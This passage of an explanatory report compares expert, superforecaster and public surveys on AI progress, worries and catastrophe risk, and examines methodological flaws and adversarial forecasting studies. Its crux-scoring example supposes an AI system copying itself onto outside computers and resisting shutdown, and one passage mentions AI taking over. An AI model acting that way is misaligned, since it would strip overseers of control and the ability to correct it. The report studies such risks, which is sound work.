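UCL also asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three per answer. Malicious use was the most common, at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%), while existential risk was at 3.4%. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers, "Our survey suggests not".

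This is compatible with ESPAI, whose median respondent gave human extinction or something similar a 5% chance. If 100 researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5% and all worried most about jobs, UCL would find that none of them named extinction as their main worry, and ESPAI would find a median of 5%.

The 3.4% also depends on how the survey team grouped the answers. They counted "alignment and control" separately, at 4.0%, although fear of losing control of AI is a common reason for fearing extinction. Other related categories were "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together these five make up at most 12%, and less if some answers belong to more than one category. A total of 12% would be slightly more than the largest single category. Even so, at least seven in eight respondents named something else, and nearly a quarter of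 the answers concerned how people use AI, so UCL's broader finding still holds.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" and not as a potential superintelligence. But their question measures what worries respondents most, not how powerful they expect AI to become, so it doesn't support a conclusion that strong.

Experts in the other surveys also cited more immediate dangers most often. Misinformation was the most common concern in ESPAI and the most common choice from UCL's list of possible harms, at 77%. In the AAAI survey, 75% named it among the most pressing ethical challenges. AAAI also asked about the supposed rivalry between researchers who work on present harms and those who work on long-term risks. Most respondents (56%) wanted the two communities to coordinate more effectively.

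### Companies and universities

UCL asked company researchers and outside academics the same questions, and their answers differed only modestly, although the story of camps puts them on opposite sides. Researchers in companies were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. They were also more likely to name hype as their main worry (7%, compared with 4% elsewhere) and slightly more likely to name jobs (9%, compared with 7%).

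Among academics, 47% said AI companies should need explicit permission to train models on people's work, as did 43% of industry researchers. The difference isn't significant. However, the industry researchers had all posted papers, and their views may differ from those of executives or engineers who never publish.

### Doubts about scaling aren't dates

The AAAI survey is best known for finding that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Scaling means making AI systems more capable mainly by using more data and computing power. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, is narrower than the survey question, which covered all current approaches.

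The question didn't ask when AGI will come, though people often read the result as a forecast that AGI is far away. A researcher might see a 20% chance that scaling alone will produce AGI by 2045 and a further 50% chance that new methods will. This person would call success through scaling unlikely but still put the chance of AGI by 2045 at 70%.

UCL's results suggest that it may be common to doubt scaling and still think AGI inevitable. In UCL's survey, 51% of researchers agreed that AGI "is inevitable", 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. If UCL's respondents had the same mix of opinions as AAAI's, 76% of whom doubted scaling, at least 27% would hold both views, because 51% and 76% add up to 127%. However, UCL's question didn't define AGI or give a date, so someone who expects AGI in 2300 could agree.

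The 76% may also reflect who answered. Among AAAI respondents who took the questions on reasoning, 62% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. Today's language models instead learn patterns from data, so people who hold that view would naturally doubt that scaling these models is enough. Such people may be more common in AAAI than among the authors ESPAI surveyed.

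The surveys are also getting old. Tech Brew points out that UCL collected its answers before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. In November 2026 an academic AI researcher wrote in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that it is now "very hard to find concrete tasks" that colleagues are sure AI won't be able to do soon. The same paper describes academics as still somewhat more cautious about speculation than people who work on AI safety. This is one person's impression, but it is a reason not to treat AAAI's 76% as current opinion. It doesn't show that the majority was wrong, because AI companies have changed their methods as well as scaling them up.

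### Support for slowing down

Questions about the pace of AI give very different results depending on what they offer.

| Survey | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, 2023 | Which rate of progress would make you most optimistic? | 35% slower, 27% current speed, 39% faster |
| UCL, 2024 | Should AI be developed as quickly as possible? | 29% yes, about 40% no |
| AAAI, 2025 | Should research pause until safety mechanisms exist? | 70% opposed |

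The same researcher could easily belong to the largest group in both the UCL and AAAI surveys and still choose the current speed in ESPAI. A researcher can reject "as quickly as possible" but still want fast progress with some precautions, or oppose a pause but still support a slowdown.

In the UCL survey, researchers who thought AGI inevitable were more likely than those who didn't to want AI developed as quickly as possible. They were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry, though only 5% did, compared with 1% of the others. The published figures don't show whether the same researchers held both views.

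Sandle reported in November 2026 that a majority of AI researchers favour slowing or stopping frontier development. This result combines two different policies and deserves little weight unless we know the sample and the exact question. Combining the policies can mislead because people may support one and not the other. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September 2026 that the American public wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In another US poll, published the next month, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

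None of these figures is an estimate of the probability of disaster. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 1% might want a slowdown because they find even that risk intolerable, or because workers need time to adapt. Another might put the chance at 20% and oppose a slowdown because they fear a less careful country would take the lead.

People inside AI companies have also asked for the option to slow down. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. A petition can't show what share of employees agree, because people who disagree don't sign. But the signatories include Jakub Pachocki, who made the enthusiasts' case with Altman, so the alarmed aren't the only ones who want the option to slow down.

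### A question that does split experts

CFR's survey, *AI and the Next Global Order*, produced the clearest two-sided split. CFR asked, "By 2035, how concentrated or diffused do you expect frontier AI capabilities to be?" Respondents answered on a 100-point slider, with two or three actors able to build frontier systems at one end and dozens at the other. The answers formed two clusters, with 46% expecting concentration and 54% expecting diffusion. Only 10% chose a score between 40 and 60.

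The split in CFR's survey concerns who will build advanced AI, not when it will come or how dangerous it will be. If experts also formed two camps about when human-level AI will arrive, their dates might show a similar split, but ESPAI's dates for HLMI don't. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal suggest that one side expects scaling to keep working, which would keep frontier AI expensive, while the other expects breakthroughs that make it cheap. Respondents may also have understood "diffused" differently. Views also differed by age, with 61% of those aged 35 to 49 expecting concentration, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and over.

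The same experts largely agreed about government. More than 80% expected international AI governance to be fragmented in 2035, and only 5% expected domestic institutions to keep pace with AI. Over 70% thought a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent. Brandt and Segal write in their article of takeaways that 70% called an accident "the most likely trigger for change", but the questionnaire asked how much each of seven events would shift respondents' expectations, not which was most likely to bring change.

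### Which findings recur

The surveys of AI researchers aren't fully independent, because many people could have been invited to more than one, and each survey either had a low response rate or didn't report one. If busy or skeptical researchers tend to ignore surveys, the results could all be biased in the same way. Agreement between the surveys is still useful evidence that AI Impacts' reputation or wording didn't produce ESPAI's main results. That evidence doesn't cover the 5% median for extinction, because the UCL and CFR surveys didn't include a question about the probability of catastrophe.

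| Finding | Where it appears | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| More AI experts are hopeful than pessimistic | ESPAI, UCL, Pew | Recurs with three different wordings |
| Many researchers see both great benefits and serious risks | ESPAI, Bao and colleagues | Recurs, but the share depends on what counts as serious |
| Misinformation is a leading concern | ESPAI, UCL, AAAI | First when people choose from a list, third when they name one worry |
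| Experts see more benefit in AI than the public does | Pew, UCL | Recurs in comparisons with the US and UK public |
| Regulation or institutions will fall short | Pew, CFR | Recurs in two very different groups, with different questions |
| The median chance of extinction or similar is about 5% | ESPAI | Several wordings, but one series of surveys |
| About 3% worry most about existential risk | UCL | Naming a single worry, and how the researchers sorted the answers |
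| 76% doubt that scaling will produce AGI | AAAI | One question about methods, with no date |
| 51% think AGI inevitable | UCL | No definition and no date |
| Researchers want AI to slow down | No consistent result | Whether the question offers a slower pace, a pause or a stop |
| Experts form two clusters | CFR | One question about who will build frontier AI, put mostly to foreign policy experts |

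## What do experts, superforecasters and the public forecast today?

The surveys discussed so far each polled people once, and most were done before mid-2025. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has asked the same people new questions roughly every month since June 2025. Its forecasts are more recent and can show whether individuals have changed their minds.

### Who is on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute looked for experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult. The institute found computer scientists through citation counts and the best-rated papers at AI conferences, and economists through their work on AI and technology. Its lists of candidates also included people who had helped build leading AI models or worked at well-funded AI companies, and research staff at policy institutes.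 Invited experts could recommend others.

By the end of the third survey, 339 experts had taken part: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The institute gives the four groups equal weight, so the policy experts don't dominate the results. More than half of the computer scientists are professors, so the panel is probably more senior than the sample in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI).

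Non-response is a problem here too, since only 280 of the about 4,000 people on the institute's lists completed a survey. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of the lists but 28% of respondents. The institute counted anyone whose work focuses on AI safety as having such ties, so people in that field seem to have been roughly twice as likely to take part as others. Critics suspected this kind of bias in ESPAI. When Murphy and colleagues reduced the weight of this group to match its share of the lists, the overall results barely changed. But their check covered questions about progress and adoption, and ties to AI safety might matter more for questions about catastrophe.

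The institute also invited 67 superforecasters, of whom 60 joined, and recruited 1,400 members of the American public. Most of these members of the public had already taken part in its long studies. The institute weights their answers by age, income, party and other traits to match the US population, but weighting can't make experienced survey-takers typical in every way.

Each survey has five or six questions, and most surveys have a theme. The fourth was about AI's effect on AI research, and the institute summarised it in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey and the median superforecaster spends 90. Experts receive about $167 per survey, and the institute awards prizes for accuracy and for well-argued explanations.

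So that it can award prizes for accuracy, the institute specifies with each question what evidence will settle it. To forecast a quantity, panelists usually give three numbers. Someone forecasting AI's share of electricity might answer 4%, 7% and 11%, meaning a 25% chance that the true figure will be below 4%, a 50% chance that it will be below 7%, and a 75% chance that it will be below 11%.

### The first forecasts, in 2025

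In the first three surveys, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, while the public's median was 10%. Murphy and colleagues compare the experts' forecast with a level of about 4% in November 2024, a fourfold increase. But panelists had seen an older estimate of 2%, so many probably thought they were predicting a ninefold increase.

The median expert also expected AI to use 7% of US electricity in 2030, up from about 1%, and 12% in 2040. The median expert expected self-driving cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, up from a baseline of about 0.25%, compared with forecasts of 12% for the public and 8% for superforecasters.

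The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 30% or less, and another quarter at 81% or more.

The broadest question used the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is for technologies of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 for those of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 for those of the millennium, such as agriculture. The rise of humans is at level 10. Panelists divided 100% among the levels according to where they thought AI would be by 2040. *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute's launch post, reports that on average experts gave a 63% chance to level 8 or higher, and the public gave 43%. For level 9 or higher, the averages were 32%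 for experts and 22% for the public.

### Experts disagree with each other more than groups do

The gap between experts and the public is small compared with the gaps among experts. On work hours, the public's median forecast was 10%, eight percentage points below the experts' median. The middle half of individual experts' medians ran from 9% to 30%. Two experts picked at random would usually be further apart than the typical expert and the typical member of the public.

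Forecasts about new medicines varied even more. The institute asked what share of sales revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered with AI. The median expert said 25%, the median superforecaster 45% and the median member of the public 15%. All three medians fall within the middle half of the experts' forecasts, which ran from 10% to 50%.

The public's median forecast was slower than the experts' on 71% of the questions that measured AI progress and faster on 21%. The two groups are closer than those percentages suggest. When Murphy and colleagues compared individuals, they found that a random expert is 16% more likely than chance to predict faster progress than a random member of the public. If chance means 50%, the expert would give the faster forecast about 58% of the time.

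The four kinds of expert are even harder to tell apart. The institute compared each pair of groups on each progress question. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 were statistically significant at the 5% level, and about 20 would be by chance. Economists don't seem much more skeptical than computer scientists, and people in the AI industry don't seem much more bullish than academics. With only 60 to 120 people in each group, though, moderate differences could go undetected.

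LEAP also helps with a problem in ESPAI's averaged curves, which can be wide because every respondent is unsure or because confident respondents disagree. Murphy and colleagues separate these by adding up two kinds of variance, the standard measure of spread:

total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's average forecasts

For work hours in 2030, the combined forecast has a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. Individual experts' uncertainty accounts for 53% of the variance, and disagreement between experts accounts for the rest. These correspond to standard deviations of about 16 and 15 points, respectively. Across all questions of this kind, uncertainty accounts for 49% of the variance and disagreement for 51%. The split depends partly on the curve fitted to each person's three numbers. Still, if experts belonged to camps that were each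 confident in their own forecast, almost all of the variance would come from disagreement.

### A 23% that wasn't a probability

Gizmodo's headline about the average expert disagreeing with Big Tech relied on a 23% chance of rapid AI progress. The institute had reported the number as a probability, but it had asked panelists a different question.

Panelists read three descriptions of AI in 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. In the slow scenario, it is a useful assistant. The institute asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. The average expert answered 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, leaving about half for the moderate scenario. The first version of the report described the 23% as the chance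 that the world would most closely mirror the rapid scenario, and the launch post called it simply the chance of that scenario.

In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), the blogger Yarrow Bouchard compares the problem to an election. If reliable polls show a candidate getting 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning could be 90% rather than 55%.

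The same thing can happen with AI scenarios. Let *p* be a panelist's probability that progress will be rapid. Let *a* be the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if it were, and *b* the share that would choose it if it weren't. The share the panelist should expect is

s = pa + (1 − p)b

These three invented panelists would all answer 23%:

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing "rapid" if it isn't | Panelist's own probability of rapid progress |
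|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 86% | 16% | 10% |
| 60% | 10% | 26% |

The first panelist expects everyone to agree and to be right, so the answer equals the probability. For the second, the true probability is less than half the reported one. The institute didn't ask for *a* or *b*, so nobody can work out the probability from the 23%.

Bouchard first criticised the question within days of the report's release on 10 November 2025, and explained the difference between shares and probabilities on 20 November. Another blogger, who writes as titotal, raised the argument with the institute. By 2 December the institute had changed the report and the launch post, which now says the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

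The institute asked the question indirectly because it pays for accuracy and so needs an answer it can check. People may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but counting the panel's votes gives a definite result. Correcting the description doesn't fix the answers, because some panelists probably misread the question and gave their own probability of rapid progress, as at least one has said he did. The 23% is likely to be a mixture of predicted votes and probabilities, which makes it poor evidence for either.

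Bouchard also objected to the scenarios themselves. Even the slow one includes AI that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots that can unload a dishwasher in some homes. Someone who expected AI to stall in 2025 had no better option than "slow". One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covers worlds slower than the slow scenario, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Both points are fair, so the 28% can't be read as a forecast of stagnation.

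Good Judgment, the company that keeps the list of superforecasters, has also complained about one of the institute's short summaries. It objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that a post about the fifth survey had lost the full report's nuance on when AI would outperform superforecasters.

### AGI and the change since 2025

In spring 2026 the institute asked directly about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and reported the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost up to five times as much as the human.

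This time the institute asked panelists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. It also asked for a date, assuming this happens. The panel's votes settle this question too.

The median expert gave an 80% chance before 2100, with a median date of 2050, a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. These dates reflect a typical expert's own uncertainty, and experts may differ from each other by more or less than that. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

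A headline that experts expect AGI by 2050 would omit the condition that AGI arrives this century. Someone who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it does, gives it a 40% chance by 2050 overall. The overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which would be in the late 2050s. For 2039, the conditional chance is 25% and the overall chance is 20%. Combining medians from two questions is only approximate, but it reflects the typical expert's view better than the 2050 date alone.

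These dates are surprisingly late compared with ESPAI's forecast of a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047. HLMI should be harder to reach than LEAP's AGI, because it includes physical tasks and has to be cheaper than people. But LEAP requires a product to be on sale and most experts to agree that it qualifies, and both could happen years after the first capable system. LEAP's definition also starts from occupations, which may have made the forecasts later, as it seems to have done in ESPAI.

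The panel expects some abilities much sooner. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete by the time a human expert would need. The institute asked when AI would succeed at 80% of tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and the median expert said 2030. Many panelists must therefore think that AI will take another decade or two to match professionals in every other desk job after it can reliably do a day's programming.

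The institute also repeated its question about the Technological Richter Scale nine months after first asking it. Experts now gave an average probability of 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. The total for a technology of the century or more (levels 8 to 10) rose from 63% to 70%, and the total for a technology of the millennium or more (levels 9 and 10) rose from 32% to 35%.

New panelists or dropouts can't explain this rise, because it also appears among people who answered both times. Their average rating rose by 0.20 levels for experts, 0.39 for superforecasters and only 0.07 for the public. The shift was small and not uniform. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% raised their rating by more than one level and 11% lowered it by that much.

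The table shows where the three groups stood in spring 2026. Its third row comes from the next survey, on risk.

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating of AI's impact by 2040, from those who answered twice | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Median year for eight-hour software tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Median chance of a major harm event caused by AI by 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |
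| Share expecting AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42% |

In 2025, where superforecasters and experts differed, superforecasters usually predicted less progress. By spring 2026, they predicted earlier dates than experts for both AGI and eight-hour tasks. It isn't surprising that they shifted more than experts did, since people who win forecasting tournaments tend to revise their forecasts often.

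The public gives the lowest answers in every row that measures AI's effects, good or bad. They are less hopeful than experts, but also think a major harm event is much less likely. Perhaps they expect AI to matter less in general. They are still more hopeful than other polls would suggest. Pew's 2024 figure for the public was only 17%, though its figure for experts almost matched LEAP's. The most likely reason is that people who enjoy long online studies are friendlier to technology than most, though a change in opinion or the wording of the questions could also explain the gap.

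About two-thirds of experts, and a similar share of the public, expect AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with half of superforecasters.

### Catastrophe

In this survey, a "major harm event" is an event caused by AI that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the institute reports that forecasters most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Experts and superforecasters gave even odds that such an event, if it happens by 2050, will happen by 2035.

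The institute asked separately about a global catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, now over 800 million people, within five years. In a survey in May and June 2026, panelists gave forecasts assuming slow AI progress to 2030 and forecasts assuming rapid progress. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the overall forecasts, which make neither assumption.

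| Median expert's chance of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

The institute describes the rapid scenario as five times as dangerous, which is right for 2050 and 2100. For 2030 the ratio is more than twelve, though the probabilities are so small that few people could confidently explain choosing 0.08% rather than 0.2%.

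Panelists explained that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever be large enough to count, and some expected smaller accidents to lead to protective rules first. Their forecasts don't quite measure how much danger speeding up AI would add, because a world with rapid AI progress might also differ from one with slow progress in other ways, such as how well governments cooperate.

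The overall 5% by 2100 in LEAP and the median of 5% in ESPAI are for different events. LEAP's figure is for a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity, while ESPAI's is for human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Extinction would also count as LEAP's disaster, so a panelist who gives that disaster 5% can't give extinction by AI more than 5% over the same period, and most would presumably give it less. ESPAI's question also counted futures in which people survive without power, which wouldn't count in LEAP's. In both surveys, the typical expert puts the risk of something terrible at a few percent.

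The median expert gave a 10% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, rising to 15% if AI progress is rapid. The typical expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

The institute now puts similar questions to AI models. In September 2026, the median forecast from four leading models was a 6% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, three times the experts' figure. The four forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

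The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute didn't count this as such a restriction, because Anthropic had already released both models.

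### The same scenario brings the largest benefits

In June and July 2026 the institute asked about benefits, again under slow and rapid progress. It published the results in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* (2026). These are the median expert's forecasts:

| | Recent level | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 2.5 million a year | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
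| US life expectancy in 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |

Under rapid progress, the median expert also expects advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. Growth in developing economies would stay close to 6%, partly because some panelists think AI and robots could take away the factory jobs that have usually helped poorer countries grow richer. Many panelists also doubt that new drugs will do much about tuberculosis or malaria soon, since people die of these diseases mainly where health systems are weak.

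Forecasters don't expect this to make people much happier. In 2025, people worldwide rated their life satisfaction at an average of 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10. Most median forecasts for 2040 are around 5.5 or 5.6, whatever happens with AI. Panelists noted that neither the 2008 financial crisis nor the COVID-19 pandemic moved the average much.

The rapid scenario thus has both the higher life expectancy and the higher risk of catastrophe. An expert who believes both forecasts can't call the expectation of rapid progress simply optimistic or pessimistic. But these are medians from two separate surveys, so they don't show how many people gave high answers to both.

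### How company leaders compare

Heads of AI companies have made much bolder predictions than the panel's median expert. The institute collected examples from late 2024 and 2025 in *Introducing LEAP*. The table shows them next to the closest LEAP forecasts, some of which are from 2026.

| Leader's prediction | Closest forecast by the panel's experts |
|---|---|
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic): AI better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027 | AGI has a 25% chance by 2039, if it comes this century |
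| Sam Altman (OpenAI): AGI "probably" during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029 | The same |
| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind): something like AGI in five to ten years, possibly nearer five | The same |
| Amodei: AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years | White-collar employment grows by 2% by 2030 |
| Elon Musk (xAI): "about right" that AI and robots will replace all jobs by 2030 | AI assists with 18% of work hours in 2030 |
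| Hassabis: AI's effect will be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution's | 35% chance of at least a technology of the millennium by 2040 |

Differences in definition explain some of this. Altman's statement doesn't define AGI, and LEAP's version requires a majority of experts to agree that it has arrived. Amodei warned that unemployment *could* reach 10–20%, which is compatible with thinking it unlikely. The median expert's forecast for white-collar work is also less reassuring than it looks, because employment would grow by 6.8% if past trends continued.

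But different definitions can't explain the whole gap. Altman's "probably" implies a chance above 50% by early 2029, while the typical expert puts the overall chance of AGI at only about 20% even a decade after that. Only a very lenient definition of AGI would reconcile the two.

LEAP's industry panelists, 20 of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, forecast much the same things as its economists and academics. This gives little support to Gizmodo's headline, which suggested that the companies as a whole disagree with outside experts. Company leaders may be unusual even within their own companies, or they may say in public what helps to raise money and recruit staff. Employees who agree with them may also have been too busy to join the panel. People at the top AI laboratories made up 18% of the institute's original lists but only 8% of respondents.

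Amodei expects both faster progress and more danger than the panel does. According to the institute, he has put the chance of human extinction in the next few decades at 25%. The median expert gives a 2% chance by 2050 to a less severe outcome, a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity.

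## Does argument bring the worried and the doubtful together?

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice tested the hopeful idea that forecasts of AI catastrophe differ so widely because the worried and the doubtful have rarely heard each other's best arguments. It brought together people who disagreed about AI risk and had them argue for weeks or months, but neither side changed its views much.

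### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and engineered diseases. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that they debated 59 questions and typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts. After that, the organisers mixed the two groups.

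Paying forecasters for accuracy is hard when a question won't be resolved until 2100. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) discusses a substitute, reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's judgments. The tournament used reciprocal scoring for distant questions and ordinary accuracy prizes for near ones, and also rewarded explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Reciprocal scoring gives forecasters a reason to study the other side's views, but no prize depends on whether their forecasts for 2100 turn out to be right.

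| Median chance by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The AI experts' estimate of the chance of extinction by AI was about eight times the superforecasters' estimate. Experts were also more pessimistic than superforecasters about nuclear weapons and disease, though the gaps were much smaller.

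Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views. They think this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence methodically, but less puzzling if they were looking for support for what they already believed, on questions where the outcome would not embarrass them soon. As evidence, they note that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were.

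The first of those patterns also has a more innocent explanation. Someone who thinks AI will be dangerous only once it far exceeds human ability would give ordinary forecasts for 2025 and alarming ones for 2100. Track records can't yet settle which group is right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025.

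Critics suggested that the participants failed to agree simply because they had never properly argued the question. Scott Alexander, in *The Extinction Tournament* on his blog Astral Codex Ten, suspected that many of them were new to the argument that AI could cause human extinction, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb it alongside a dozen other topics. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Another forecaster, Damien Laird, thought the discussion tailed off as the tournament went on.

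### Eleven people on each side

The follow-up addressed these complaints by including fewer people, giving them more help and covering only AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 22 people argued about the subject for eight weeks in April and May 2023.

The eleven skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the chance of human extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT and explained their reasons well. The eleven people in the "concerned" group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended or approved the experts in this group.

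These skeptics were willing to estimate the probability of extinction, and many of them found their own low estimates worrying. They have little in common with Bender and Hanna, who regard such probabilities as fantasy.

The skeptics read arguments for concern about AI risk and questioned specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for the points on which their disagreement depended. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 hours for the median concerned participant.

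They were forecasting an "existential catastrophe", meaning extinction or a collapse that keeps the population or the world economy tiny for a million years.

| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even this small shift owed little to argument. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them credited the response of politicians and the public to AI that spring, after the release of GPT-4. Discussion had its clearest effect on a participant who went from 65% to 55%. This person was swayed by the thought that AI might take over without killing everyone, which is far from the skeptics' view.

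One skeptic raised their forecast for purely logical reasons. They had put the risk at one in a hundred million, then realised they had perhaps a 50% chance of revising that figure within seven years, almost certainly upwards. Anyone who expects to raise a forecast later should raise it now, so the skeptic multiplied the figure by ten.

Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding explains the disagreement. At the end of the study, they asked everyone for the best arguments on each side, and each group's account of the other side's case closely matched that side's own. Both groups could explain, for example, that killing every human is hard and that competition pushes AI companies to be careless. The researchers concede that a deeper understanding might take longer than eight weeks.

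Projects of this kind, known as adversarial collaborations, often end this way. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one said somebody's beliefs had changed. Another 24% said nobody's had, and about 41% said it was complicated.

### How to score a crux

Future events might change people's minds even if arguments don't, so Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for cruxes. These are mostly questions that will be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change participants' forecasts for 2100. A good crux has a plausible answer that would change forecasts, so an event that would terrify everyone but that nobody expects scores badly.

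Suppose Nora is worried about AI, Omar isn't, and their crux is whether a leading AI system will copy itself onto outside computers by 2030 and resist being shut down.

| | Nora | Omar | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100, as of today | 20% | 1% | 19 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if the event happens | 30% | 5.5% | 24.5 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if it doesn't happen | 10% | 0.5% | 9.5 points |
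| Chance that the event happens | 50% | 10% | |

Each person's numbers have to fit together. Omar's 1% is 5.5% weighted by a tenth plus 0.5% weighted by nine tenths.

To work out the expected gap, we need one probability for the event, although Nora and Omar disagree about it. Rosenberg and colleagues take the geometric mean of the two people's odds. Nora's odds are 1 to 1 and Omar's are 1 to 9, which gives √(1 × 1/9) = 1/3. Odds of 1 to 3 are a probability of 25%, so the expected gap is

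0.25 × 24.5 + 0.75 × 9.5 = 13.25 points

The crux should therefore close 5.75 of the 19 points, or about 30% of the gap.

Nora and Omar disagree about how likely the event is, so each expects the other's forecast to move closer to their own. If Omar is right about the event's probability, Nora will on average come down from 20% to 12%, and he will stay at 1%. If Nora is right, Omar will on average go up from 1% to 3%, and she will stay at 20%. If they agreed on the event's probability, neither could expect the gap between their forecasts to shrink, however alarming the event was.

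The study's own scores use a logarithmic scale instead of percentage points, because going from 0.1% to 0.2% doubles a risk, while going from 15% to 18% barely changes it. For two forecasts *a* and *b*, the disagreement is

D = (a − b) × [log(a/(1 − a)) − log(b/(1 − b))]

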